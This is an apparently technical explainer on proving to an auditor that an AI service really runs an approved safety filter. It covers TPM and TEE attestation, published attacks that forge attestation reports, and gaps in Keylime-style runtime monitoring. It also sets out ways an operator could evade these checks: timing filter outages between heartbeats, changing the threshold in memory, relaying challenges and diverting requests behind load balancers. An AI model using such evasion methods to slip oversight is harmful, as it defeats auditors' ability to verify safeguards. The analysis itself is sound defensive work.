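| Assumption | How it could fail | False statement that would then pass |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer certified only keys in genuine chips | It certifies a key that an ordinary program holds | "A TPM produced this quote" |
| The keys have not leaked | The operator extracts the attestation key and signs whatever register values it likes | "This server loaded the approved filter and the 0.80 settings" |
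| The first measuring code is sound | An altered CRTM records the hash of the original firmware | "This server started with the approved firmware and kernel" |
| Firmware reports its own version truthfully | Old firmware with a known flaw reports the repaired version's number | "This machine has the latest security fixes" |
| The verification service is honest | It reports a pass for evidence that failed, or that nobody sent | "The server passed" |

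In the toy example, the edited log failed because replaying it gave 9, but the TPM had signed 78. An operator with the TPM's attestation key could sign 9 instead, and the edited log would pass every step. That key lets the operator imitate only one server, but anyone with the key that a manufacturer uses to sign certificates could certify any number of chips that don't exist.

A faulty CRTM or a dishonest verification service can let the same server pass without a stolen key.

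### How AMD ties a signing key to a firmware version

A flaw in AMD's processors has seriously tested the fourth assumption. The flaw, which AMD disclosed, could let a local administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD issued a fix, and a confidential virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the fix is in place. But this check only works if a machine without the fix can't produce the same report.

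AMD's SEV-SNP design tries to ensure this with a chain of hashes, which Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe. Each chip contains a secret root seed. When the machine starts, read-only code in the chip hashes the seed repeatedly and hands only the result to the firmware. Newer firmware receives a value with fewer hashes applied:

value_255 = root seed

value_(i−1) = H(value_i)

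Firmware at security version 10 receives the seed hashed 245 times, and version 3 receives it hashed 252 times. Version 10 can therefore compute version 3's value by hashing seven more times, but version 3 would have to reverse the hash to get version 10's. The signing key depends on this value, so old firmware should be unable to sign as new firmware. The real design repeats the process for three layers of firmware and microcode.

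Anyone who learns the root seed can compute the key for every firmware version. Shen and Qin extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They needed administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. With the seed, they could forge valid reports for any version.

Shen and Qin's attack has two stages, MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage as a legacy attack that firmware has prevented since 2021. However, an attacker can install older firmware, and Shen and Qin report that the chip's read-only code has no protection against this. AMD told them that the second stage required no action because it depends on the first.

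That reply is hard to reconcile with AMD's own threat model, which treats the host's software as hostile. It also doesn't help an auditor, because a minimum firmware version rule relies on the version number in the attestation report, and on EPYC Milan processors the operator may be able to forge that report. An auditor should probably not accept SEV-SNP reports from these processors as evidence when the operator controls their firmware.

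### When the operator owns the building

Chip makers designed confidential virtual machines mainly to protect cloud customers from the host's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* treats everything outside the processor package as untrusted, including the memory and the wires leading to it. But it does not cover attacks that tap those wires, disturb the chip's voltage or open its casing. The hardware's host is supposed to prevent those.

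The MITRE draft makes the same division. Spina and colleagues consider adversaries including a malicious insider at the cloud provider who controls the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), the network and the disks, but they leave physical attacks on the chips to the provider's physical security controls.

Relying on the provider to prevent physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer, who usually fears a dishonest employee or an intruder more than a plot by the provider itself. In an audit, though, the operator is the party under examination, and it may own the building and the machines and employ the guards. Relying on the operator to prevent physical attacks then leaves the most important adversary out of consideration.

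*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a TEE's attestation certifies what code is running but gives no evidence of where the processor is. Memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them later, but it does not promise protection against someone who attaches equipment to a running machine. An operator with custody of the machine can do this without anyone outside knowing.

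Attestation is still useful for catching an honest operator's mistakes, such as the failed update on forty machines. It also makes cheating harder, because an operator that wants to run the 0.99 settings file unnoticed has to tamper with hardware or steal a key instead of editing a file. Several employees would probably have to know, and any of them might report it.

### What researchers have broken

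Published attacks show how much effort such tampering takes. *TPM-Fail* (2019) recovered signing keys from some TPMs by measuring how long they took to produce signatures. *faulTPM* (2023) attacked AMD's firmware TPMs, which run on a security processor inside the main chip. By disturbing that processor's voltage, the researchers exposed the TPM's complete internal state, including its keys. After doing this once, they could expose the state again just by rereading the flash chip that stores the firmware.

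Later attacks targeted memory. Server processors encrypt what a TEE writes there, but deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the memory traffic can spot repeats and use them to work out secrets. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back from the memory encryption in Intel's earlier SGX protection for personal computers. Intel made the change to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

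| Research | Access needed | Cost or time | Claim lost | Fix or reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail (2019) | Software that can request and time signatures | No special equipment | Only the TPM could have signed this | Firmware updates |
| faulTPM (2023) | Physical | Voltage attack needed once per chip | Keys in AMD's firmware TPM are secret | The flaw is in the hardware |
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical, or sometimes software | $10 | Memory in an AMD TEE is isolated | AMD mitigations for some aspects |
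| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Under €50 | Memory in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP is isolated | Extra protection on some newer Intel chips |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation keys are secret | Out of scope, according to Intel |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | An Intel TDX or SGX report came from a TEE | None planned by AMD; out of scope for Intel |
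| FABRICKED (2026) | Administrator control of the host | Software only | A protected machine is intact on some AMD Zen 5 chips | Firmware updates, released or planned |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Administrator control of the host and its firmware | Software only | Any SEV-SNP report from EPYC Milan | AMD says firmware has stopped the first stage since 2021; no action on the second |

The BadRAM cost comes from SecurityWeek and the Battering RAM cost from KU Leuven, whose researchers took part in that work. Keysight (2025) prices the devices in Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Earlier research put the cost of tapping a server's memory at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

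TEE.fail matters most for an audit because Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks had marked "UpToDate", meaning fully trusted. Attestation for both TDX and SGX depends on a single Intel-signed component on each machine. With that component's key, they could sign any report on any computer, even one without a TEE. An operator that extracted such a key could report that a computer with no filter was running the approved one.

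The researchers also signed forgeries for real applications. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running a language-model interface and other software without TEE protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine. A feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software didn't prevent this, because it doesn't hide the memory from equipment attached to it.

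Neither AMD nor Intel has changed its position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD rules out mitigations because physical attacks are outside the SEV-SNP threat model. Intel also classes the attack as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change how current chips encrypt memory.

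In response to the earlier attacks, Intel recommended a memory integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. The mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect reads and writes to the wrong part of memory. TEE.fail only monitors memory traffic, so the mode is unlikely to stop it.

A vendor may still fix an attack that it considers out of scope, but an auditor can't count on that. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack that requires physical access, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025.

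The software attacks need only administrator powers, which an operator already has. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware updates for what appears to be the flaw behind FABRICKED. AMD has also released fixes for another flaw, described in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, that could let a hypervisor interfere with a running virtual machine. Requiring a minimum firmware version is a good defence against flaws like these, as long as the operator can't forge the version number.

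### Who comes between the chip and the auditor

The evidence may also pass through other companies before the auditor sees it. Spina and colleagues ask operators to disclose these companies and define three types of *trust anchor*, based on who takes part in the checking.

| Type | How the evidence reaches the auditor | Whom the auditor trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon-rooted (type A) | Certificates lead from the chip directly to its manufacturer's public root | The manufacturer, as issuer of certificates |
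| Provider-mediated (type B) | The cloud provider checks part of the evidence and usually returns a signed result | The manufacturer and the cloud provider |
| Vendor-service-mediated (type C) | A service run by the hardware vendor checks the evidence or issues the result | The vendor, as manufacturer and as operator of the service |

In one server, the processor's report might be silicon-rooted while the GPU's evidence goes through its vendor's service. NVIDIA runs such a service, which compares a GPU's report and the processor's measurements with reference values. An auditor who accepts its result without repeating the check is trusting NVIDIA to run the service honestly and keep it secure.

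Spina and colleagues do not rank the types, since a customer that already trusts its cloud provider loses little by accepting the provider's checks. But if the operator under audit is also the cloud provider, a provider-mediated result means the operator is checking its own evidence, so the auditor should insist on silicon-rooted evidence. Spina and colleagues call that policy "Provider-Independent" and expect end users who did not choose the provider to adopt it.

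The policy requires the auditor to run the verification or pay someone independent to do it. It doesn't solve the problem of physical access, because an operator who has extracted a chip's key can forge a report with a valid certificate chain to the manufacturer.

### An auditor who distrusts the vendor's home state

All the policies in the MITRE draft trust the chip manufacturer. They differ in how far they trust cloud providers and vendors' services, including when the provider is in another jurisdiction. *AMD SEV-SNP* acknowledges that its design replaces trust in many parties with trust in one.

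Suppose two governments agree to limits on AI systems, and one sends an auditor to inspect a company in the United States. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the auditor might worry that the American government could make one of them certify a key that isn't in a genuine chip, or hand over a secret that lets someone forge reports. Either would let the company pass with any filter or none, and the auditor couldn't detect it from the quote. The worry is hypothetical, but treaty inspectors would have to take it seriously.

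Buying from both Intel and AMD wouldn't help, because the same government has authority over both. Arm, a British company, designed the CCA protection, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no widely available hardware for it when they wrote *Proof of Cloud*. A TPM from a European manufacturer would provide a signature that no American company had certified. But the measurements it signed would still come from software running on an American processor, so they could be false even if the signature was trustworthy.

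### Seals and inspection

The devices used in the 2025 attacks go between a server's memory and its motherboard. An inspector who opens the server can look for one, and a tamper-evident seal can show whether anyone has opened the case since. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an outside party could certify where the hardware is and that no one has tampered with it, with sensors to detect intrusion. The paper cites Apple as an example.

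Inspection works much better if it starts before the operator has the machines. Otherwise, the operator could extract a key and remove the device used to extract it before the inspector arrives. The key would still work, even on another computer. The auditor therefore needs custody records from the factory onwards, or has to supply the processors and seal the servers before handing them over.

Opening every server is impractical in a large data centre, so the inspector would probably take a random sample. If 50 of 1,000 servers contain a device, an inspector who opens 50 at random has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one server contains a device, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

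The smaller fraud is less useful if the auditor has an inventory of which key belongs to which server, because faking a thousand servers would then require extracting a thousand keys. Seals don't protect against software-only attacks, such as the one on EPYC Milan. They also break whenever a technician replaces a faulty memory module, so someone the auditor trusts has to watch the repair and fit a new seal.

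### Chips from two vendors

Requiring evidence from two vendors' chips may not force an operator to defeat both. TEE.fail tested a similar setup, attacking applications that relied on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the Intel report, they passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without having to break the GPU.

A shared nonce, which Spina and colleagues require, wouldn't necessarily prevent this. It shows that both chips answered the same challenge, but an operator could pass the challenge to a GPU in another machine. Something the operator can't forge has to tie both chips to the same machine.

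Even with a secure connection, both chips are in the same building and under the same operator's control. If attacking each one costs less than $1,000, requiring both might raise the total cost to $2,000. A second vendor gives better protection against a mistake or dishonesty at the first, since two vendors are less likely to share a flaw or cooperate in a fraud.

### Revoking keys

Checking for revoked certificates helps only if the manufacturer knows that a key has leaked, and an operator that extracts a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone. The certificate stays valid until someone finds out, perhaps through a whistleblower or because the same key appears in two places.

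Revoking a key also casts doubt on older evidence. If the manufacturer revokes a key in October, the auditor may not know whether the operator extracted it in September or the previous March. The auditor then has reason to doubt every quote signed with that key since the last independent evidence that the machine was intact, such as an unbroken seal.

The manufacturer could instead revoke every chip vulnerable to an attack, without waiting for evidence of a leak. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all server TEEs on hardware that was commercially available when they wrote. Revoking all of those would cause many honest operators to fail attestation and leave auditors with few machines that could attest.

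### Machines in someone else's building

Hosting the servers with a third party restores the division that TEEs were designed for, in which the operator controls its software and the host controls physical access. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for them. This helps an audit if the owner is an independent host, but if the owner is the operator, it proves that the party being audited controls the machines, which it should not.

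The auditor also has to know that a report comes from the host's data centre. The simplest method is for the host to publish a list of the processors in its buildings. Each Intel processor has a unique identifier that the list could use, and AMD reports can carry a signature from a key unique to the chip, which would serve the same purpose. If an operator extracts a key from a processor at its own premises, that processor won't be on the list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

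*Proof of Cloud* goes further by combining evidence from the processor's manufacturer with evidence from the host. In the version for customers who rent a whole physical machine, it works roughly like this:

1. The machine starts its hypervisor through Intel TXT, and the TPM records the measurements.
2. The host seals a virtual TPM's attestation key to those measurements, so the key works only if the approved hypervisor is running.
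3. The confidential virtual machine provides a report from the processor and a quote from the virtual TPM, both of which cover its start-up.
4. The verifier checks that the measurements match and that the host's certificate vouches for the TPM.

Rezabek and colleagues built this on Intel machines in Google's cloud. Their design relies on the host having no incentive to attack. They argue that a cloud provider that attacked machines in its own data centre would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. If the connection between the TPM and the virtual machine fails, the verifier has only the ordinary TEE's protection.

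The economic argument is plausible for a small AI company that rents a few racks from a large provider. It is weaker if the provider owns part of the AI company or depends on it for much of its revenue. It doesn't apply if the AI company runs its own cloud, as Google does, because the company would then be certifying its own TPMs. An auditor who relies on a third-party provider should examine the ownership and contracts between the two companies, and check the provider's access records to see whether the AI company's staff have been near the machines.

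## What can change after the measurement is taken

ADMIN Magazine's *Detecting system compromise* explains that integrity tools have traditionally hashed software on disk or in memory before it runs. A quote may not come until weeks later, and this gap exists even if every chip, key and company behind the quote is trustworthy.

### Three changes on the example server

In the toy example, IMA's register holds 37 after the server loads the approved filter and the 0.80 settings. Suppose someone then runs a new program that measures as 88 and deletes its file an hour later. If the IMA policy covers the program, the kernel measures it when it starts, and the register goes to 7 × 37 + 3 × 88 = 523, which leaves a remainder of 18. Deleting the file doesn't change the register. A quote three weeks later still covers the 18, and the operator has to include the 88 in the log or the replay will fail.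 Only a reset clears the register, and the reset count in the next quote would show the reset.

A change made only in memory leaves no such trace. The filter reads its threshold from the settings file once and keeps the number in memory. An attacker who exploits a bug in the filter might overwrite that number, changing 0.80 to 0.99. The server has not started a program or read a file, so the kernel has nothing to hash and the register stays at 37. An administrator could make the same change with a debugger. IMA would probably record the debugger, unless it was already in the log, but not what the administrator did with it.

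The third case, in which the filter crashes or an administrator stops it, needs no attack. IMA makes an entry when a program loads but not when it ends, so the log still lists the approved filter and settings. Restarting the filter adds no entry either, because IMA records each version of a file only once between reboots. The auditor therefore can't tell from the log alone how long the filter ran.

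### Repeated quotes with Keylime

The simplest way to narrow the gap is to ask for quotes more often. The open-source system Keylime automates this with an agent program on each server, a registrar that stores the servers' keys, and a verifier. According to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), the verifier requests a quote and the logs from the agent in each round and runs the usual checks on them. Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* states that a single measured file that isn't on the list of approved hashes puts the server in a failed state.

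*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested this by running an unlisted script on a server. Keylime detected it in under one second. Keylime can then revoke the keys that the server uses for network and disk encryption, which cuts the server off. In the same paper, compiling a Linux kernel as root, so that IMA measured everything the job touched, showed no noticeable overhead from IMA. *TPM-Attest* reports that a repeat check with Keylime takes under three seconds, so checking a single server every minute should be easily practical.

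Frequent quotes help with the new program, because the auditor learns about it within seconds instead of weeks. They also leave less time for an operator to restart the server with different software and restart it again before anyone looks. But they don't help with the other two changes. *TPM-Attest* lists Keylime as not inspecting running memory. If the filter stopped on the first day of a month and the auditor took a quote every second for 30 days, they would have about 2.6 million valid quotes, all with the same 37.

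Old quotes are also worth keeping for an audit. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a version of Keylime that stores past evidence for later replay. An auditor who arrives in October can check what a server reported one afternoon in March. If version 3.1 of the filter is later found to have a flaw, the auditor can also check the stored evidence against a different policy to see which servers would have failed.

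### False alarms and missed programs

Software updates make this kind of monitoring difficult because the verifier fails every server that loads a new file before the file's hash is on the list. Updating one common library could therefore set off alarms on a thousand servers, and each would look much like an alarm about an attacker's program.

Ruffin and colleagues met this problem in the experiments mentioned earlier, which were part of a 2025 case study of Keylime in practice. According to *PRA-TLS*, the remedy was to generate the policy dynamically so that it keeps up with updates. If the operator hashes an update's files and approves them before any server installs them, an unknown hash is still a useful warning. But if staff clear alarms by adding whatever hashes the servers have reported, the policy will soon allow anything that runs.

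Sturmann and Peters (2025), who build remote attestation tools, write in *Toward usable open source remote attestation for cloud and edge* that the technology needs easier policy generation, understandable results and a way to handle updates before it is feasible in the field. Keylime's developers count wrongly failing a server as a successful attack on Keylime, just like wrongly passing one, because other systems may act on the result and spread the failure through the network.

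Keylime can also miss programs that it should catch. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, reported two weaknesses to the Linux-integrity mailing list after testing Keylime in a simulated deployment. Both occur because IMA records each file only once. Keylime lets users exclude folders from checking, and a program that first ran in an excluded folder may not appear in the log again after someone moves it to a folder that Keylime does check. Also, if an old, vulnerable program ran before an update, someone can run it again after the update without adding a log entry. An auditor should therefore read the list of exclusions as carefully as the list of approved hashes, and might ask for a restart after each security update.

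### MITRE's three layers of evidence

Detecting changes that IMA doesn't record requires examining the running system. In their MITRE draft, Spina and colleagues combine such checks with the start-up evidence in three layers.

| Layer | Question about the example server | When software collects the evidence | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware? | Mainly at start-up | Pass or fail |
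| Image | Did it load the approved filter and settings? | At start-up and when containers start or change | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | Are the kernel and the programs still behaving as expected? | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

A failure in any layer fails the whole server, but an alert does not. Alerts let operators watch for unusual behaviour and refine their rules before enforcing them. An operator may use only the first layer or the first two, and the missing layers don't affect the overall verdict, so a server can pass with no runtime evidence. Spina and colleagues require the operator to disclose which layers are active, and an auditor should look for that disclosure before reading the verdict.

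In part of the runtime layer, monitoring software checks the kernel. It hashes the table the kernel uses to find the code for each program request and the table that handles interrupts, then compares both hashes with their values at boot. It also compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list. These checks matter to the filter because a modified kernel could send IMA false hashes. According to the draft, however, they can miss changes made through the kernel's own tracing features, which can redirect a function without altering either table. A more thorough monitor also lists those redirections.

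Other software records each program start and each outgoing connection, and compares them with what the operator expects. On Linux it usually uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. These records fill one of IMA's gaps, because starting the same filter again produces a second record. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) applies the approach to AI agents on supercomputers, with a check every second. It defines the agent's permitted behaviour in a profile, and anything the profile omits counts as allowed. It also detects a violation only after the first harmful step.

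Spina and colleagues say their runtime evidence doesn't reveal an attacker who keeps to the expected behaviour, and doesn't cover the content of permitted traffic. It also misses attacks that change only a program's data, such as the flag that marks a user as an administrator. The filter's threshold is this kind of data, so changing it from 0.80 to 0.99 in memory would probably go undetected by all three layers.

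Hashing a program's code again while it runs would reveal a changed instruction, but not every attack changes the code. *PRA-TLS* does this hashing whenever an application connects to the verifier, and the whole connection took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with under 3 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted one. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026), which checks applications that control mobile networks, reports an overhead of only milliseconds, but warns that an attacker can leave the measured code alone and run malicious logic outside it. Most of a program's data can't be checked by hashing either, because unlike the code, it changes constantly and so has no approved hash.

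### Heartbeats and the longest unnoticed outage

A *heartbeat* is a short signed message that a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. In the MITRE draft, every message carries a timestamp and a counter that only goes up, so nobody can resend an old one. A server fails automatically if it sends no evidence for twice the reporting interval, which is 120 seconds by default.

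These heartbeat messages come from the monitoring software, which keeps running after the filter has stopped, so the filter has to send its own to show that it is running. Inside a TEE, it can sign them with a key that the attestation report ties to its code. On an ordinary server, an administrator could copy the key and have another program send the messages. The filter could also include the threshold it holds in memory, which would expose a change to 0.99 as long as the code that reports the number is intact. Even then, a filter whose scoring has frozen might keep sending heartbeats from another part of the program.

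How long the filter could be off without anyone noticing depends on what the monitor looks for:

| Situation | What reveals it | Longest time before that |
|---|---|---|
| The whole server goes silent | The silence limit | 120 seconds |
| The filter stops, and each check confirms whether it is running | The next check | 60 seconds |
| The same, but the operator withholds one report | The silence limit | 120 seconds |
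| The filter stops, and no rule requires it to be running | Nothing | No limit |

The third row gives the longest outage that these settings allow if the monitor works properly. Suppose a report goes out at noon and the operator stops the filter a moment later. The report due at 12:01 never arrives. Just before 12:02, the operator restarts the filter and sends a good report. The filter has been off for almost two minutes, and the server never failed. At 30 answers a second, about 3,600 answers would have gone out unfiltered. The operator could repeat this, so the auditor should count missing reports even when no silence reaches the limit. A record of program starts would also help, because it would show the filter starting every two minutes.

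The stopped filter in the last row is more worrying because stopping it takes no cunning. Most of the runtime evidence in the draft is good for detecting unexpected events, such as new programs or connections, and a stopped filter causes none. Unless a rule requires the filter to be running, a server could pass a check every minute for a year without it.

Spina and colleagues suggest that a server's working credentials last no more than two or three reporting intervals. If the operator lets them expire instead of revoking them, a failed server could keep working for two or three minutes after the outage is noticed.

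They also recommend letting an outside party request a check at any moment, which makes it harder to schedule outages around the checks. If an operator turns the filter off for one hour a day, a check at a random time has about a 4 per cent chance of falling in that hour. With one random check a day for 30 days, the chance that at least one falls in the hour when the filter is off is about 72 per cent.

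### Control-flow attestation

Researchers have also tried to attest the path that a program takes through its own code. In *control-flow attestation*, the program or the hardware extends a running hash at each step:

path_new = H(path_old || next block of code)

A simple filter receives an answer, scores it, compares the score with the threshold, and either blocks or releases the answer. That gives two approved paths, each with its own hash. If an attacker makes the program jump from receiving an answer straight to releasing it, the resulting hash matches neither. Checking the hash would therefore catch some attacks that leave every byte of the code unchanged.

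A verifier that checks only whether the path is approved wouldn't catch the 0.99 threshold. An answer that scores 0.90 should be blocked, but with the threshold at 0.99 it follows the release path, which is also approved. To spot the error, the verifier would also have to know the score and the threshold.

Control-flow attestation also slows the program down and changes its timing, because it records each step. This is a serious problem for real-time devices. The number of valid paths also grows quickly. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 of them, and a loop can add many more. This is manageable for a small device that runs one simple program, but it would be far harder for a Python filter serving many users at once, partly because the path through the interpreter depends on the script. In *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a review of 110 papers published from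 2020 to 2025, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck describe even ordinary hardware-based attestation as little used in networks that are supposed to check each device before granting access. An auditor is unlikely to encounter control-flow attestation on a production AI server soon.

### Checking the monitor

A runtime monitor is software, so it can have flaws, and an operator can alter it or switch it off. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw in Keylime that let an attacker register a different TPM under an existing server's identifier and then impersonate that server. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:2298* (2026) announces a fix for another Keylime flaw, which allowed administrative operations without proper authentication.

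The monitor's settings need as much attention as its code. In the MITRE draft, the software that judges the evidence runs in or near the TEE, because a kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory and the raw evidence is sensitive. Outsiders receive only a signed verdict. That verdict is still a validly signed pass if the operator has turned off the kernel check or deleted the rule that the filter must be running. Spina and colleagues therefore recommend recording a hash of the monitor's own policy in the image evidence, as with the filter's settings. The auditor can then check it against the policy they agreed to.

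The monitor is measured when it loads, so like the filter, it can be changed afterwards. The silence limit covers a monitor that stops, but one altered in memory is harder to deal with because it can keep sending good reports. *Attestation is All You Need* assumes that the kernel and the program collecting the evidence are trustworthy. It is safer to run the monitor in a confidential virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the kernel it watches, so that an attacker who controls the kernel can't rewrite it. Nothing watches the monitor there, so the auditor has to trust it based on its launch measurement and a review of its code.

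## Showing that real requests passed through the component

A monitor can confirm every minute that a server is running the filter, even if that server receives none of the users' requests. An operator with a thousand servers could keep a few correctly configured to answer the auditor's challenges and send users to the rest. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence that links users' requests to the attested server.

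### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes an attack on a user who wants to check their own PC through its TPM. Malware on the PC forwards the user's challenge to another computer, which belongs to the attacker and has loaded approved software. That computer's TPM signs a genuine quote, the malware passes it back, and the user concludes that the infected PC is safe. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

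The quote passes every cryptographic check because the manufacturer's certificate doesn't identify the machine that contains the chip. In an audit, the operator controls both machines, so the attack doesn't need malware.

Parno considered timing the reply, since a distant machine should take longer to answer. But TPMs then needed half a second or more to sign, long enough for a signal at the speed of light to circle the earth about four times. Timing looks even less promising in a data centre, where the two servers may be a few metres apart. Disconnecting the PC from the network doesn't work either, because an attacker can extract the key from their own TPM and build it into the malware. Parno's preferred remedy was a special port connected directly to the TPM, which manufacturers seemed unlikely to add. A more practical remedy was to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's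 case.

An inventory of which key belongs to which server serves the same purpose as that label. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) automates this for TEEs. The organisation managing the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares this with the identifier in the attestation report. The comparison detects reports relayed from machines outside the organisation, and it added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. It does not detect a relay between two of the operator's own servers, because both have valid certificates. Even a perfect inventory shows only which server answered the challenge, and users' requests may go to a different one.

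### Tying the evidence to the connection

The usual remedy is to tie the attestation to the connection that carries the requests. Software in a TEE can put the hash of a public key in its report. If the same key secures the client's connection, the client can check the report to tell that the attested software is at the other end.

Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, built this into TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic:

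1. When the server program starts inside the TEE, it generates a new key pair and obtains a signed report containing the public key's hash.
2. It adds the report to the certificate that it presents to clients.
3. The client checks the report and confirms that the hash matches the public key in the certificate.
4. The two sides complete the connection, which the server can do only if it has the private key.

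This requires no change to TLS. An unfiltered server can copy the report, but it can't complete the connection without the private key, so it can only forward the encrypted traffic to the attested server, where the auditor wants it to go.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat client that follows a similar order. Before sending any messages, the client requests evidence from the server's AMD processor and Nvidia H100 GPU and compares the launch measurement with a published value. It then sends the user's messages, encrypted so that the TEE can read them but the rest of the server can't.

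The protection fails if the private key exists anywhere else. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses designs in which the evidence attests to a long-lived key. Someone with a copy of that key can set up a connection from an ordinary machine and present fresh, genuine evidence from the attested server. That machine reads the request, passes it to the real service and returns the real answer, so the client notices nothing.

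Gu and colleagues focus on keeping the request secret, but an operator could use the same arrangement to divert some requests to an unfiltered model. The auditor should therefore ask where the key came from. An operator that generated the key and installed it on the servers already has a copy, but if the measured program generated the key and never releases it, the operator would have to break into protected memory to get one.

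Their own system, TLSLatch, attests something that lasts only as long as one connection. In TLS 1.3, both sides normally create a temporary key pair for each new connection and exchange the public halves. TLSLatch puts this value in the report:

data = H(role || group || Y)

Y is the server's temporary public key, the group identifies the mathematical system that both sides use, and the role marks the key as the server's. The client computes the same hash from the key it received and sends its request only if the two hashes match, so a stolen certificate key alone is not enough to impersonate the server.

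Gu and colleagues measured that TLSLatch completed one-kilobyte requests in 57 to 66 per cent less time than a system that runs one encrypted connection inside another. TLSLatch depends on the server's kernel and TLS software to keep the temporary key private. It also checks each connection only once, so a connection that stays open for hours could continue without a new check after the filter changes.

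### When a load balancer ends the connection

In a large service, users rarely connect directly to the server that runs the model. A load balancer receives their requests and distributes them among many servers. The encrypted connection often ends at the load balancer so that it can read each request and choose a suitable server.

If a load balancer decrypts the client's connection, the attestation report is no longer tied to the request. The connection uses the load balancer's key, which doesn't match the key in the report from the filter's server. If the client accepts the report anyway, the report shows only that a server running the filter exists somewhere behind the load balancer. The load balancer can send the decrypted request to any server, including one without the filter.

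There are two usual fixes. With *TLS passthrough*, the load balancer forwards traffic without decrypting it, and the TLS connection ends inside the attested server. With *inner encryption*, the client encrypts the request for the attested server before sending it over an ordinary TLS connection to the load balancer, which can remove only the outer layer of encryption. Gu and colleagues give Alibaba Cloud's confidential model service as an example. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also encrypts requests so that only attested servers can decrypt them.

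| Where the encryption ends | What the load balancer can do with a request | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At the load balancer | Read it and send it to any server | The evidence doesn't cover the request |
| At the attested server, through passthrough | Forward it or drop it | The load balancer can't choose a server by reading the request |
| At the attested server, through inner encryption | Remove the outer layer, then forward it or drop it | Extra software for the client and a second layer of encryption |

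Both repairs depend on the client to check the evidence. An ordinary browser has no list of approved measurements, and TLS allows it to ignore certificate extensions it doesn't recognize. An operator could therefore give attested connections to the few clients that check and send everyone else to unfiltered servers. Apple can prevent this because it also writes the software on its users' devices. An auditor of a public chatbot can't assume that any of the chatbot's users check the evidence.

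### Proof-of-Guardrail

Even when a request reaches the attested server, the software there might skip the filter. Proof-of-Guardrail, the system from Jin and colleagues, deals with this by putting the filter on the only route between the user and the model. It is for developers who run a private AI agent and need to prove that they apply a public filter, or *guardrail*, without revealing the agent's instructions, which may be a trade secret.

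It works like this:

1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings into a public wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent, including its use of tools.
2. The TEE measures the wrapper as it loads.
3. The wrapper then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
4. For each request, the agent produces a response under the guardrail's control, and the wrapper obtains a new signed report containing

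   data = H(request || response)

5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public wrapper, and hashes the request and response to see whether they match the report.

The report therefore concerns one particular answer, and the developer can't produce a matching report for an answer from an unfiltered copy of the agent. This depends on the wrapper's code being public. The hardware would sign any hash the wrapper supplied, so the user has to know from the code that the wrapper requests reports only for answers that have been through the guardrail.

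Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that used GPT-5.1 as its language model. The TEE was an AWS Nitro Enclave. A program inside the enclave relayed all the agent's calls to the language model and applied the guardrail to them. The agent had no other model available. They tested two guardrails, the content filter Llama Guard 3 and Loki, which picks out factual claims in an answer and checks them by searching the web.

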